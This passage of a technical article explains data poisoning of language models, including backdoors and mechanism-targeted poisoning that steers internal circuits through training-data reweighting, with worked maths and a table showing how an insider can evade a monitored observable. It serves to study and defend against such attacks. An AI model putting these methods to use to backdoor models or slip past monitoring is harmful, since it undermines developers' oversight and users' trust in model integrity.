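# Data Poisoning Aimed at a Model's Internal Mechanisms, and How to Defend Against It

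## Data poisoning, backdoors and neural network circuits

Data poisoning means changing a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker usually plants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a cue the attacker chose, called the trigger. For instance, a backdoored road-sign classifier might label every stop sign correctly except those with a particular sticker.

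Most poisoning research deals with attacks like that one, where the attacker picks a behaviour and trains the model to produce it. In 2025 and 2026, researchers published methods for estimating how training data shapes a network's internal mechanisms. An attacker might use these methods to target a mechanism instead, and so change whatever behaviour depends on it.

### From a corpus to a circuit

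A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. It works in layers, each of which multiplies the previous layer's outputs by weights, adds constants and passes the result through a simple non-linear function. A language model takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next.

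Training runs the network over a large body of text, the corpus, and penalises each prediction according to how little probability it gave to the token that really came next. The average penalty is the loss:

L(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w)

Here w stands for the weights, xᵢ for a stretch of context, yᵢ for the token that followed it and n for the number of predictions. A prediction that gives the correct token a probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss, and the loss grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The training algorithm takes a small batch of text, calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss on that batch, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process with the next batch. Each document in the corpus therefore influences the weights, if only slightly, so anyone who can add a document to the corpus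 can influence them.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Their survey covers mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what a model has learned after training. A central object in that field is the circuit, a group of network parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. In transformers, the design behind most language models, many of those parts are attention heads, which let one position in the text draw information from earlier positions. Every position produces two lists of numbers, a query and a key, and the head draws most heavily on the positions whose keys match the current position's query.

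The best-studied example is the induction circuit, which continues a pattern that has already appeared in the text. Suppose a story introduces a Mrs Oduya, and a page later the text reaches "Mrs" again. A model with this circuit will predict "Oduya", even if the name never appeared in its training data. In the small two-layer models that *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) examines, the circuit uses heads in both layers. At the position of "Oduya", a first-layer head records that the previous token was "Mrs". At the second "Mrs", a second-layer head issues a query that matches any position with that record. It therefore attends to "Oduya" and copies that token towards the output, which raises its probability. The same thing happens for any sequence of the form A B … A.

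Changing this small circuit can alter a broad capability as well as the handling of repeated names. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, found that strengthening induction heads during training improved the model's in-context learning, which is its ability to pick up a task from the prompt alone, and that weakening them impaired it.

According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), many induction heads arise in parallel and their effects add up. If researchers disable the strongest head, weaker ones take over with almost no loss of accuracy. This makes defense harder, because a mechanism may not be confined to a single component that defenders could find and delete.

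### Poisoning, triggers and attack success

The US standards institute NIST (2025) distinguishes data poisoning, in which the attacker inserts or modifies training samples, from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the model and its parameters. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) make much the same distinction in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, and complain that researchers use "poisoning" for both and "stealthiness" for several unrelated things. Their complaint is fair, and numbers from different papers are often less comparable than they seem.

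The standard score for a backdoor is the attack success rate. Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026), in *Pick Your Poison*, write it as

ASR(S) = (1/|T|) Σ 1[ f_S(τ(x)) exhibits the target behaviour ]

where S is the set of poisoned examples, f_S the model that results from training on them, T a set of test inputs x that played no part in training, and τ the operation that adds the trigger to an input. The bracket counts 1 when the behaviour appears and 0 when it doesn't, so the formula gives the share of triggered inputs on which the attack works. A useful backdoor must also leave ordinary performance alone, or the developer will notice. Some researchers add a test with near-triggers, cues that resemble the real one, to check that nothing else sets the behaviour off.

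A trigger can be a writing style, a topic or a type of request, as well as an odd string of characters. Some poisoning attacks don't use a trigger. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a range of attacks, from sabotage, which makes a model worse at its job, through political bias and simple backdoors, to what Banerjee and Aarne call secret loyalties, where a model works for the attacker across many situations without a trigger. They regard simple backdoors as already feasible and secret loyalties as beyond the models they considered.

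Poisoning is older than deep learning. NIST traces it to attacks on worm detection in 2006 and spam filters in 2008. Backdoors in neural networks date from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which described the sign classifier with the sticker. In that attack, the attacker controlled the whole training process. Later that year Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, needed only to poison the data to make face-recognition systems identify anyone wearing a certain pair of glasses as a chosen person. Attacks on small language models followed around 2020. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, attacked the later stage of training in which a model learns to follow instructions. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*,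 attacked pretraining, the first and largest stage, which uses more text from the open web than anyone can read. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after the models were trained further as chatbots, but the one meant to defeat safety training did not. By 2025 poisoning had also been done outside the laboratory. Banerjee and Aarne report that a lone security researcher placed text in public code repositories, that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 trained on it, and that users could then get past the model's safeguards.

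### What an attacker can change, and what an attacker can see

These attackers differ enormously in the access they need, and the term "white-box" is used inconsistently to describe it. NIST defines a white-box attacker as one who knows everything about the system, including its training data. Muhamed and colleagues use the term for access to the victim model's parameters, activations and gradients. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to a malicious model builder, who can poison any share of the data, whereas an outsider has to keep the share low to avoid detection. The term thus covers both what an attacker can see and what an attacker can change, and it is clearer to describe these separately.

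The grid below does this. It includes experiments that were not designed as attacks but used the kind of access an attacker would need. A dash marks a combination not tested in any of the works named here.

| The attacker can… | …and sees nothing of the victim | …and sees a similar proxy model | …and sees the victim's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add documents | Chen, Liu and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues | Wan and colleagues; not attacks: Wang and Murfet (bracket task), Chen, Luo and Pan (synthetic text) | Gradient-based selection methods that Muhamed and colleagues use as baselines |
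| Edit existing documents | Wikipedia edits timed for a data dump (a feasibility estimate that Zhang and colleagues cite) | – | – |
| Reweight or delete documents | – | Not an attack: Wang and Murfet (induction circuit) | Not an attack: Chen, Luo and Pan (removing and repeating samples) |
| Alter the training process | Tampering with a code library, in the taxonomy of NIST | – | Gu and colleagues; *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* |

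Some of these placements need explaining. Wan and colleagues had no access to the victim's weights, so they trained a related model and used its predictions to choose their poisoned examples. The main method of Muhamed and colleagues fits no column well because it doesn't use a model's internals but does require a few hundred trial runs, each of which involves fine-tuning a model and measuring how often the attack works. The right-hand column is a little artificial for attacks on pretraining, because the victim's weights don't exist yet when the attacker prepares the data. The attacker could see at most an earlier version or another model trained in the same way. Wang and Murfet are in the middle column because they took measurements on one trained model and then trained new ones with the same architecture.

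The third row deserves more attention than it gets. Someone inside a company, or a supplier who assembles datasets, could change how often a model sees certain documents without writing any new text. An outsider can imitate extra weight by publishing more text of the same kind, but has no comparable way to remove text from a developer's corpus. Fendley and colleagues found that almost all the literature covers insertion or substitution, and that deletion is nearly unstudied. This gap hardly matters for backdoors, since the training data must contain something that teaches them, but it matters for attacks that suppress a circuit, because deletion is the obvious way to carry them out.

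The left-hand column contains no experiments on internal mechanisms. Attackers have planted backdoors without examining a model's internals, but everyone who has deliberately steered a circuit first took measurements inside some model.

### Attacks on outputs and attacks on mechanisms

In an output attack, the attacker specifies what the model should produce, such as a refusal, gibberish or insecure code in response to a trigger. The attacker doesn't care which weights training finds to produce that output. In a mechanism attack, or mechanism-targeted poisoning, the attacker specifies the model's internal computation.

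Wang and Murfet, following earlier work by Li and colleagues, trained small transformers on the toy problem of judging whether a string of brackets is well formed, as (()) is and ))(( is not. They excluded from the training data every string that, like ))((, has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order. Two rules then fit all the remaining examples. One checks that the brackets nest properly, and the other checks only that there are as many opening brackets as closing ones. A model that follows either rule scores perfectly on the training data, and would score perfectly on any test that samples strings in the same way, but the two rules give different answers for ))((. Some independently trained models learn the nesting rule and others learn the counting rule, even when trained on identical data.

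An attacker might want a model to learn the counting rule so that it later accepts malformed strings as valid. An output attack would add malformed strings labelled "valid" to the training data, where a careful reviewer might spot them. A mechanism attack would use only correctly labelled strings and shift their mixture until training favoured counting. *Patterning* takes its name from this kind of reasoning, which works back from a desired internal structure to the data that produces it.

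Ordinary testing has trouble detecting both attacks because a test reveals tampering only if it includes an input on which the clean and tampered models differ. For a backdoor, those inputs contain the trigger, which the tester doesn't know. Zhang and colleagues found that without the trigger, models carrying their gibberish backdoor produced text that was indistinguishable from a clean model's by their measure. For a mechanism attack, the inputs form a whole region that the test's designers never sampled, quite possibly because the training data lacks them too. Holding back part of the training data as a test set, the most common check in machine learning, leaves the same gap.

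D can also be empty, because many settings of a network's weights compute the same function. Two models can therefore differ internally but give the same output on every possible input, so no output test could tell them apart. An attacker would presumably benefit from such a difference only if later training turned it into a difference in behavior.

Mechanism attacks look easier to catch than backdoors in one respect. A tester may never find a backdoor's secret key, but the counting rule has no key, so anyone who tries a string like ))(( exposes it at once. Anyone can also exploit it, which an attacker might not want. The two kinds of attack overlap, however. Every backdoor runs on some mechanism, and Gu and colleagues pictured theirs as two networks folded into one, with the first doing the assigned task and the second detecting the trigger. A mechanism, in turn, is useful only if it affects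 some output. The attacks differ in what the attacker targets, and therefore in where a defender has to look.

No known published attack has used poisoned data to target a large language model's internal mechanisms, so the case for taking the threat seriously is inferred from separate results. Wang and Murfet sped up, delayed and nearly prevented the formation of the induction circuit by reweighting data. Chen, Luo and Pan changed when the circuit formed by removing or repeating selected samples. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) reports that the effect of giving data extra weight depends on when in training this is done. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in models of very different sizes with the same 250 documents. Muhamed and colleagues showed that an attack's success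 rate can range from 3% to 80% depending only on which poisoned examples the attacker picks.

Nobody has yet shown that as few as 250 documents could redirect a circuit. The 250 documents in the study by Souly and colleagues taught a simple association between a trigger and gibberish. Chen, Luo and Pan intervened on up to a tenth of the training samples. Wang and Murfet controlled the weight of every token their language model trained on, and that model had 3 million parameters, 200 times fewer than the smallest model Souly and colleagues poisoned in their main experiments.

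## Working backwards from an internal structure to training data

Steering a mechanism with data takes two calculations. The first estimates how much each kind of document strengthens or weakens the mechanism, and the second finds a mixture of documents whose combined effect is the desired change. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) worked out the first in *Structural Inference*, and Wang and Murfet later added the second.

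The approach comes from physics. A physicist can learn about the inside of a magnet by applying a weak magnetic field and measuring how much the magnetisation changes. The change per unit of field is called the susceptibility. Baker and colleagues treat a trained network as the magnet and a small change in its training data as the field.

### The models around a trained model

Training ends at one setting of the weights, w*, but many nearby settings predict almost as well. Some weights can change freely without affecting the loss, while others can change only if further weights change to compensate. Wang and Murfet assume that this pattern of slack reflects the computation the network performs. To measure it, they give every setting w a probability:

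p(w) ∝ exp{ −nβ Lₙ(w) − (γ/2) ‖w − w*‖² }

Lₙ(w) is the average loss on n training examples. The probability falls as the loss rises and as w moves away from w*, and β and γ set how quickly. With β = 1 and without the second term, this is the Bayesian posterior for someone who considered every setting of w equally likely before seeing the data. Baker and colleagues added the second term because sampling the posterior of a whole network is infeasible and they wanted to study one particular trained model.

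An observable, φ(w), is any number computed from the weights. The method uses its average over the posterior, written ⟨φ⟩ or μ, because the average also depends on how the loss changes around w*. For an attention head, Wang and Murfet freeze every weight outside the head, vary the weights inside it and take the resulting rise in loss as the observable. Their small language model has 16 heads, which gives 16 averages. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) uses the losses of a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers, on sets of test questions. The mathematics is the same for both, so the choice of observables largely determines whether someone is targeting a mechanism or a behaviour.

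### Why training favours simpler solutions

For the bracket task, Wang and Murfet needed an observable that would predict which of two rules a network learns when both fit the data perfectly. They used the local learning coefficient, λ, which measures how tightly a solution constrains the weights around it. Take all the settings near w* whose loss is within ε of the loss at w*, then halve ε and see what fraction of them remains:

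λ(w*) = −lim log₂ [ vol(ε/2) / vol(ε) ] as ε → 0

Here vol(ε) is the volume of the region that those settings fill. Suppose a network had four weights, and its loss rose like the sides of a bowl in all four directions. The region's width in each direction would be proportional to √ε and its volume to ε², so halving ε would leave a quarter of the volume, and λ would be 2. If the loss were completely flat in two of the directions, the region would shrink only in the other two, so half the volume would remain and λ would be 1. A bowl in d directions has a coefficient of d/2, but real networks can have much lower coefficients because their losses are flat in many directions.

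A lower coefficient means a simpler solution, in the sense that it takes fewer bits to specify weights that implement it. The theory behind the coefficient, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, gives the posterior odds between two solutions A and B:

log [ p(A) / p(B) ] ≈ n (L_B − L_A) + (λ_B − λ_A) log n

If both solutions fit the data equally well, the first term is zero and the simpler solution is more probable. With a million training examples, a coefficient lower by 1 makes A roughly a million times more probable than B, ignoring smaller terms. But simplicity decides the outcome only when the two fit almost equally well, because the first term grows in proportion to n and the second only with log n. B could cancel A's advantage if its loss were about 0.000014 lower per example.

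An attacker who wants a network to learn the counting rule can therefore look for correctly labelled strings that raise the coefficient of the nesting solution or lower that of the counting solution. Data can change these coefficients because the loss landscape depends on it. *Susceptibilities and Patterning* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) shows that in a perfectly bowl-shaped landscape, a small change in the data has no leading-order effect on the coefficient, which stays at d/2 however steep the bowl is. The response comes from the ways the landscape departs from a bowl.

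Researchers estimate the coefficient as nβ(⟨Lₙ⟩ − Lₙ(w*)), the average rise in loss from w* to nearby parameter settings, multiplied by the constant nβ. This estimate is a posterior average, so the method can treat it like any other observable.

### Estimating what a document does without retraining

Let q be the original mixture of training data and q′ some other data, perhaps a single document. Shifting a small fraction h of the total weight from q to q′ gives the mixture

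q_h = (1 − h) q + h q′

The susceptibility χ of an observable is the rate at which its average changes as h increases from zero, divided by the constant nβ. It can be calculated from a covariance, without retraining the model on each new mixture, which would be infeasible for millions of documents.

Write ΔL(w) for the loss of setting w on the new data minus its loss on the old. The shift changes the loss of each setting by hΔL(w), and so multiplies its probability by exp(−nβhΔL(w)). After rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1, the new average is

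⟨φ⟩_h = ∫ φ(w) p(w) e^(−nβhΔL(w)) dw / ∫ p(w) e^(−nβhΔL(w)) dw

Differentiating the numerator at h = 0 contributes −nβ⟨φΔL⟩, and differentiating the denominator contributes +nβ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩. Dividing their sum by nβ gives

χ = −( ⟨φΔL⟩ − ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩ ) = −Cov[φ, ΔL]

The shift moves probability towards settings that do relatively well on the new data. The average of φ rises if those settings also tend to have a high φ, and doesn't change if φ and ΔL are uncorrelated.

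For example, suppose φ is 1 in half of the nearby settings and 3 in the other half, so its average is 2. One document's loss is 0.2 above the ordinary loss in the first half and 0.2 below it in the second. The covariance is −0.2, so χ is 0.2. If nβ is 50, shifting 1% of the weight to this document should raise the average of φ by 50 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.1. The exact increase, found by reweighting the two halves, is 0.0997.

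Physicists know this identity as the fluctuation–dissipation theorem, and Wang and colleagues trace a Bayesian version to a 1996 statistics paper. *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models* (2026) states it for any observable with a finite average, even when different weights can give the same predictions, so it doesn't depend on features particular to neural networks.

Elliott and Murfet use a simulated magnet to show how much such fluctuations can reveal. The magnet is a 20-by-20 grid of spins that each point up or down, divided by a wall with a one-site gap. They measured how a single spin varied with the total of each half. At moderate temperatures, the spin's covariance with its own half was more than 25 times its covariance with the other half, so the measurements showed which half it was in without any inspection of the grid. Near the temperature at which the whole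 magnet aligns, the ratio fell towards 1 and the measurements no longer revealed the wall. In a network, β acts as the inverse temperature, so a badly chosen value could presumably hide structure in the same way.

To estimate the covariance, researchers sample nearby weight settings using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a noisy version of ordinary training. The procedure starts at w* and repeatedly takes a small step that lowers the loss on a batch of data, adds random noise and pulls the weights slightly back towards w*. The noise keeps the weights from settling, so they move through nearby settings, visiting each region roughly in proportion to its probability. At intervals, the researchers record the observable and the loss on every document of interest. The estimate is the covariance between these two records, with its sign reversed. Baker and colleagues average over several independent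 runs and sample each attention head's weights with all the other weights frozen.

The same sample of settings can be used for any number of documents. The susceptibility to a new mixture is the average of its documents' individual susceptibilities, so measuring each document once gives the first-order effect of every possible mixture. This average leaves out interactions between documents, which can matter when an attacker picks a set of them. The shift can also be something other than a choice of documents. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) derives a formula for grids of occupied and empty sites, where h is a parameter of the physical system that generates the grids.

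A positive susceptibility means that giving a document more weight raises the observable. For attention heads, Baker and colleagues subtract each head's average and then also use the sign to infer the head's role. The value is negative if changes to a head that make a token less probable also tend to raise the overall loss, and from this they infer that the head helps predict the token. They take a positive value as evidence that the head suppresses the token. Some heads had positive values on repeated phrases, which suggests that these heads work against the induction circuit.

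These quantities are closely related to influence functions, the older way to estimate how one training example affects a model. A classical influence function multiplies the gradient of the observable by the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix that describes how the loss curves, and then by the gradient of the document's loss. Elliott and Murfet show that when the loss has a single bowl-shaped minimum, the susceptibility agrees with the influence function to leading order. Flat directions contribute most to both, because the model can move along them and change its prediction for a document with little effect on its overall performance. In completely flat directions, which are common in neural networks, the Hessian has no inverse, so the classical formula can't be used, but the covariance is still well defined.

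### Inverting the response

With several observables and many kinds of document, the susceptibilities form a matrix, also written χ, with a row for each observable and a column for each kind of document. If dh lists small changes in the documents' weights and dμ lists the resulting changes in the observables' averages, then, leaving out the constant nβ,

dμ = χ dh

This equation predicts the effect of a given change in the data. Patterning starts with the desired effect and solves for the change:

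dh = χ† dμ

χ† is the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse, a substitute for the ordinary inverse that exists for every matrix. The ordinary inverse doesn't work here because there are usually far more documents than observables, so infinitely many data changes have the same predicted effect. The pseudoinverse selects one of them. If no change can produce the target, it gives the change that comes closest.

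When no observable's row in χ is a linear combination of the others, χ† equals χᵀ(χχᵀ)⁻¹. This formula scores each document by how well its effects match the target, after correcting for overlap between the observables. In the bracket task, χ has two rows, one for each solution's coefficient. If the rows are uncorrelated and equally large, each string's score is the difference between its two susceptibilities. Wang and Murfet used this difference to choose which kinds of string to add before retraining, and this changed how often networks learned each rule.

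But to calculate the rows, they needed trained networks that already followed each rule. They could make one known solution more likely than another, but they could not have used the calculation to work out how to produce a solution no network had yet learned.

### Cheap, expensive and unreachable targets

Some internal changes need a much larger shift in the data than others. The singular value decomposition, a standard way to take a matrix apart, shows which:

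χ = Σ σₐ uₐ vₐᵀ

Each term is called a mode. It pairs a pattern in the data, vₐ, with a pattern in the observables, uₐ, and the singular value σₐ measures how strongly the two are coupled. Shifting the data by one unit along vₐ moves the observables by σₐ units along uₐ and has no effect on the other modes. Moving the observables by one unit along uₐ therefore takes a data shift of size 1/σₐ. This shift is only 0.1 when σₐ is 10, but it is 10 when σₐ is 0.1, which is far from small. A target at right angles to every mode with a non-zero σₐ is unreachable, because no reweighting of those documents has a first-order effect on it.

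In Wang and Murfet's small language model, the first mode accounted for 95.75% of the variance in the susceptibilities, and the second, which they associate with the induction circuit, for 2.24%. Variance is proportional to the square of the singular value, so a given change along the second mode requires a data shift about six and a half times as large as the same change along the first. For the fifth mode, with 0.24% of the variance, the factor is about 20. The first five modes together covered 99% of the variance, so the other eleven were very weakly coupled to the data.

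The modes also don't necessarily match the parts that an attacker or a defender has in mind. Wang and Murfet point out that their second mode reflects the balance between the induction circuit and the rest of the model, so pushing along it changes more than one circuit.

An unreachable target gives a defender little assurance, because it is unreachable only with the kinds of document already in the matrix. An attacker who writes a new kind of document adds a column, which may make the target reachable.

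### The smallest shift and the fewest documents

Wang and Murfet call the pseudoinverse's answer the minimum-norm intervention. The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes, and minimising it is different from minimising the number of documents an attacker has to touch. Suppose a thousand documents each have a susceptibility of 1, and the target is to move an observable by 1. Changing one document's weight by 1 does this, and so does changing all thousand by 0.001. The total change is the same, but the sum of squares is 1 in the first case and 0.001 in the second, so the pseudoinverse spreads the change over all thousand documents. That suits a developer who controls the weight of everything in the corpus, but an outsider who has to place each document would much prefer to change only one.

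In the reward-model experiment, Wang and colleagues calculated a separate weight for each of 74,508 training pairs, each made up of a preferred answer and a rejected one. For one target, 5.3% of the weights were negative, and for another, 18.1% were. A negative weight means training the model to do worse on an example, which goes further than deleting it. For these pairs, the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers. They call this a heuristic because the swap reverses the direction of the training step but also changes its size. Ordinary text has no preferred and rejected answers to swap, and someone who can only add documents can't give existing ones a negative weight.

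These restrictions affect how much an attacker must change the data, as a small example shows. Suppose a corpus contains three kinds of document among much other text. Their susceptibilities are (2, 1, −2) for the attacker's target observable and (1, 0, 1) for another observable that the defender monitors. The attacker wants to raise the target by 1. In the table, positive numbers mean adding weight to a kind of document and negative numbers mean removing it.

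| Method | Change to each kind | Target moves by | Monitored observable moves by | Total absolute change | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudoinverse, monitored observable held still | (2/9, 1/9, −2/9) | 1 | 0 | 5/9 | 1/9 |
| Add the first kind only | (1/2, 0, 0) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Add only, monitored observable held still | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Add and remove, monitored observable held still | (1/4, 0, −1/4) | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/8 |

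The pseudoinverse solution has the smallest sum of squares, but its total change of 5/9 is larger than the 1/2 that the attacker needs when adding only the first kind of document. Adding only that kind moves the monitored observable by 1/2, so it risks detection. The first and third kinds both raise the monitored observable, so an attacker who can only add documents and wants to leave the observable unchanged has to use the second kind alone. This requires a total change of 1, twice what the attacker would need without monitoring.

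The last row shows a limit to this defence. An insider who can also remove documents can offset the first kind against the third and need only 1/2, the same as without monitoring. If the defender also monitored an observable that responded to the second kind alone, the outsider would have no undetectable attack using these three kinds, but the insider's attack would still work. Monitoring can therefore increase the amount an attacker needs, depending on what the defender monitors and what the attacker can change.

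### Where the calculation can fail

This arithmetic assumes that small shifts have proportional effects. In the earlier example with two halves, shifting 1% of the weight to the document had almost exactly the predicted effect. For a shift of 50%, the same formula predicts that the average will rise from 2 to 7, but it can't exceed 3, the highest value in any of the nearby settings. Practical interventions are often large in this sense. Wang and colleagues calculate that the changes they aimed for in their observables were about as large as the observables themselves. They use the theory only to choose the direction in which to change the data, and they regard the success of such large changes as an experimental finding that the theory does not explain.

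A second assumption is that training behaves like sampling from the posterior. Real training follows a single path downhill from a random start, and nothing guarantees it will end at the solution with the highest posterior probability. Wang and Murfet cite some theoretical and experimental support but call the assumption a hypothesis. The timing is also mismatched, because they measured susceptibilities around finished models but applied the resulting changes from the start of training, when the weights were quite different. This could be serious, since *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* reports that influence depends on timing.

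The sampling also adds errors. *Linear Response Estimators for Singular Statistical Models* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) proves that the estimates converge to the true susceptibilities as the amount of data grows and β shrinks at a suitable rate. The proof assumes exact samples from the posterior, and the paper leaves open how far the noisy sampling procedure departs from these. With a fixed step size, that procedure is known to have a bias that remains however long it runs.

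Good estimates of the susceptibilities do not guarantee a good estimate of the inverse, as Wang and colleagues note. The pseudoinverse divides by each singular value, so it magnifies errors in the weakest modes. Suppose a mode's true strength is zero, so no data change can move it, but sampling noise makes the estimate 0.001. The pseudoinverse then multiplies that part of the target by 1,000, producing a very large data change that has no effect. A standard remedy is ridge regularisation, which replaces 1/σ with σ/(σ² + r) for some small positive r. With r = 0.01, the factor for the spurious mode falls from 1,000 to about 0.1, while a mode of strength 1 is barely affected. For any fixed r, the regularised inverse converges to its true value as data accumulates. Wang and colleagues used the ordinary pseudoinverse and did not test whether regularisation would have changed their results.

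The measurements also take a lot of computation. Wang and Murfet estimate that training their small language model took about 15 million forward passes, each of which runs the model once on one sample. Measuring enough susceptibilities for the induction experiment took about 7.7 billion, roughly 500 times as many. For the 9-billion-parameter reward model, Wang and colleagues needed about 2,000 hours on B200 graphics processors. Wang and Murfet expect measurement to take less computation relative to training as models get larger. The computation needed to train a model well grows with the square of its size, while the computation needed to measure a fixed set of components in a finished model grows only in proportion to its size.

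## Experiments that changed internal mechanisms by changing the data

To test whether these calculations can steer a mechanism, researchers have to change the data, retrain the model and examine its internals. Several groups did this in 2026, mostly with small models.

Some of the changes these experiments produced would be far more useful to an attacker than others. Making a mechanism form sooner than it otherwise would may barely change the finished model. Suppressing a mechanism removes a capability. Selecting between two mechanisms that both fit the training data changes what the model does on unfamiliar inputs. Installing a mechanism that ordinary training would never produce would be the most powerful change, but the evidence for it is the weakest.

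### Turning the induction circuit up and down

Wang and Murfet measured how all 16 attention heads of their small language model responded to each token in a large sample of the training text, then scored every token on the mode they associate with the induction circuit. Most tokens with strongly negative scores were ones a model can predict by copying from earlier in the same text. For example, a rare biological term scored negative only from its second appearance on.

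Wang and Murfet then trained 16 new models from scratch, four for each setting, with the loss on those tokens multiplied by 0, 1, 2 or 4. Tokens with mildly negative scores got multipliers in between, and all other tokens kept a weight of 1. To check whether the circuit had formed, they used the prefix matching score, which measures how strongly a head attends to the token that followed the current token the last time it appeared.

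With a multiplier of 0, almost no induction heads appeared. With multipliers of 2 and 4, they appeared earlier and reached higher scores. The models with unchanged weights usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while the models with a multiplier of 4 often had three. The first-layer heads that record the previous token followed a similar pattern.

The experiment therefore made a circuit form sooner, strengthened it and suppressed it, each time as predicted. It didn't install a new circuit, because this one forms in ordinary training. It also can't rule out that the suppressed circuit would have formed very late in training. To save computation, Wang and Murfet measured only enough text for about 4,000 training steps and reused it until about step 20,000. The circuit normally forms well before then, but the original model trained for 50,000 steps.

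A multiplier of 0 only partly deletes a token. The model isn't trained to predict it but still reads it as context for later predictions. This requires control of the training code, so someone who can only plant or remove documents can't do it.

Suppressing the circuit also changed how the heads responded to word fragments, word endings, numbers and opening brackets. When Wang and Murfet compared one model from each setting on the original text, the unweighted model had the lowest loss and the model with a multiplier of 0 had the highest. Most of the loss curves separated at about the time the circuit normally forms. A developer would have noticed this by comparing against a clean run, which isn't available to a developer who trains a large model only once.

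The experiment's main weakness is that Wang and Murfet compared their models only with an unweighted baseline, and not with models in which they had simply reweighted every repeated pair of tokens. The results show that data can control this circuit. But researchers already knew that induction heads depend on repetition, and the simpler reweighting, which takes much less computation, might have worked just as well.

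### A new structure from edited text

In two smaller experiments, Wang and Murfet edited the text by hand, without calculating which edits to make. They used a map on which each token is a point and tokens lie close together if the attention heads respond to them similarly. On the ordinary model's map, spaces that follow long runs of other spaces form a projection ordered by the length of the run, which the researchers call a fin. When they shortened every run of spaces in the corpus to a single space and retrained the model, the fin broke up.

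They then tried to create a fin by giving each closing curly bracket in the corpus a 50% chance of being replaced with a run of up to 50. The retrained model's map had a new fin, in which brackets were arranged by how many others came before them.

This experiment came closer than any other in this group to installing something new. But a fin is only a pattern in how the heads respond. Wang and Murfet did not trace a circuit behind it or show that it affects what the model does with ordinary text. They also drew this map from the edited corpus. A map drawn from ordinary text, which has few long runs of brackets, might show much less of the new structure.

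On the original text, the model with the new fin had almost exactly the same loss as the original model, so a defender testing it on ordinary text would have seen no sign that its internal responses had changed. Inspecting the modified corpus would have revealed the tampering, though, because about half of its closing curly brackets had been replaced with long rows of them.

### Choosing between two bracket rules

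In the bracket task, a network can learn either a nesting rule or a counting rule. Wang and Murfet took 30 networks from the earlier work by Li and colleagues and measured their susceptibilities to 1,024 training strings. For each rule, they picked the three networks that followed it most clearly. Then they looked for strings that raised the local learning coefficient of one group much more than that of the other.

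Two kinds of string stood out. "Almost nested" strings are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end, as in `(())))`. "Almost equal" strings have two more brackets of one kind than of the other, as in `))(())`. They also spend at least as much of their length with too many closing brackets as with too many opening ones. Both rules reject these strings, so "invalid" is the correct label under either one. Wang and Murfet replaced randomly chosen invalid strings with thousands of newly generated examples of each kind.

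For each dataset, they trained 100 networks and tested them on the strings excluded from training, such as ))((. A network that follows the nesting rule scores close to 1 on these, and one that follows the counting rule scores close to 0.

| Training data | New strings | Share of the original data removed | Average accuracy on the excluded strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | None | 0.310 |
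| More "almost nested" strings | 18,300, each used twice | 18% | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | 19,000, each used four times | 34% | 0.497 |

All 100 networks trained on the "almost nested" set learned to count, because correctly labelled examples had eliminated the other of the two solutions. This is the clearest case of selection in the literature on patterning and the result closest to a mechanism attack.

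However, most networks trained on the original data already learned to count, so the intervention strengthened an existing tendency. Pushing training towards nesting took more data and had less effect. Wang and Murfet think this is because "almost equal" strings were already fairly common. Of 100,000 random strings, about 3,700 are almost equal and only about 500 are almost nested, and adding examples of a rare kind changes the mixture more. If that holds generally, an attacker would have the most effect by adding kinds of document that the corpus barely contains. The same attack would raise such a kind's share of the data from well under 1% to 18%, which a defender could easily detect by counting documents of each kind.

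The "almost equal" set also worked for a different reason than Wang and Murfet intended. They designed it to raise the coefficient of the counting solution, which would make training less likely to find that solution. When they checked 15 of the original networks, the coefficient had fallen in all of them, and had fallen much further in those that followed the nesting rule. They had made nesting easier instead of making counting harder. They suggest that the change was too large for a theory of small changes. With the "almost nested" set, the coefficient rose substantially for nesting and hardly moved for counting, as planned.

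The calculation was therefore useful for finding the examples that mattered, but unreliable for explaining why they mattered. The researchers also used their own judgement to choose which strings to copy. The strings that most strongly favoured nesting were valid, but the researchers couldn't see what these had in common, so they copied the invalid strings that ranked close behind. They did not test replacing the same amount of data with strings chosen in a simpler way. Repetition alone can't explain the results, though, because both modified datasets contained many repeated strings and they moved the networks in opposite directions.

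### Deleting and repeating natural text

Chen, Luo and Pan used influence functions instead of susceptibilities and ran their experiments on four open language models from the Pythia family, with 14 million to 160 million parameters. They restricted the influence function to the weights of one attention head to estimate how each training sample would affect that head's ability to copy the right token in repeated random sequences.

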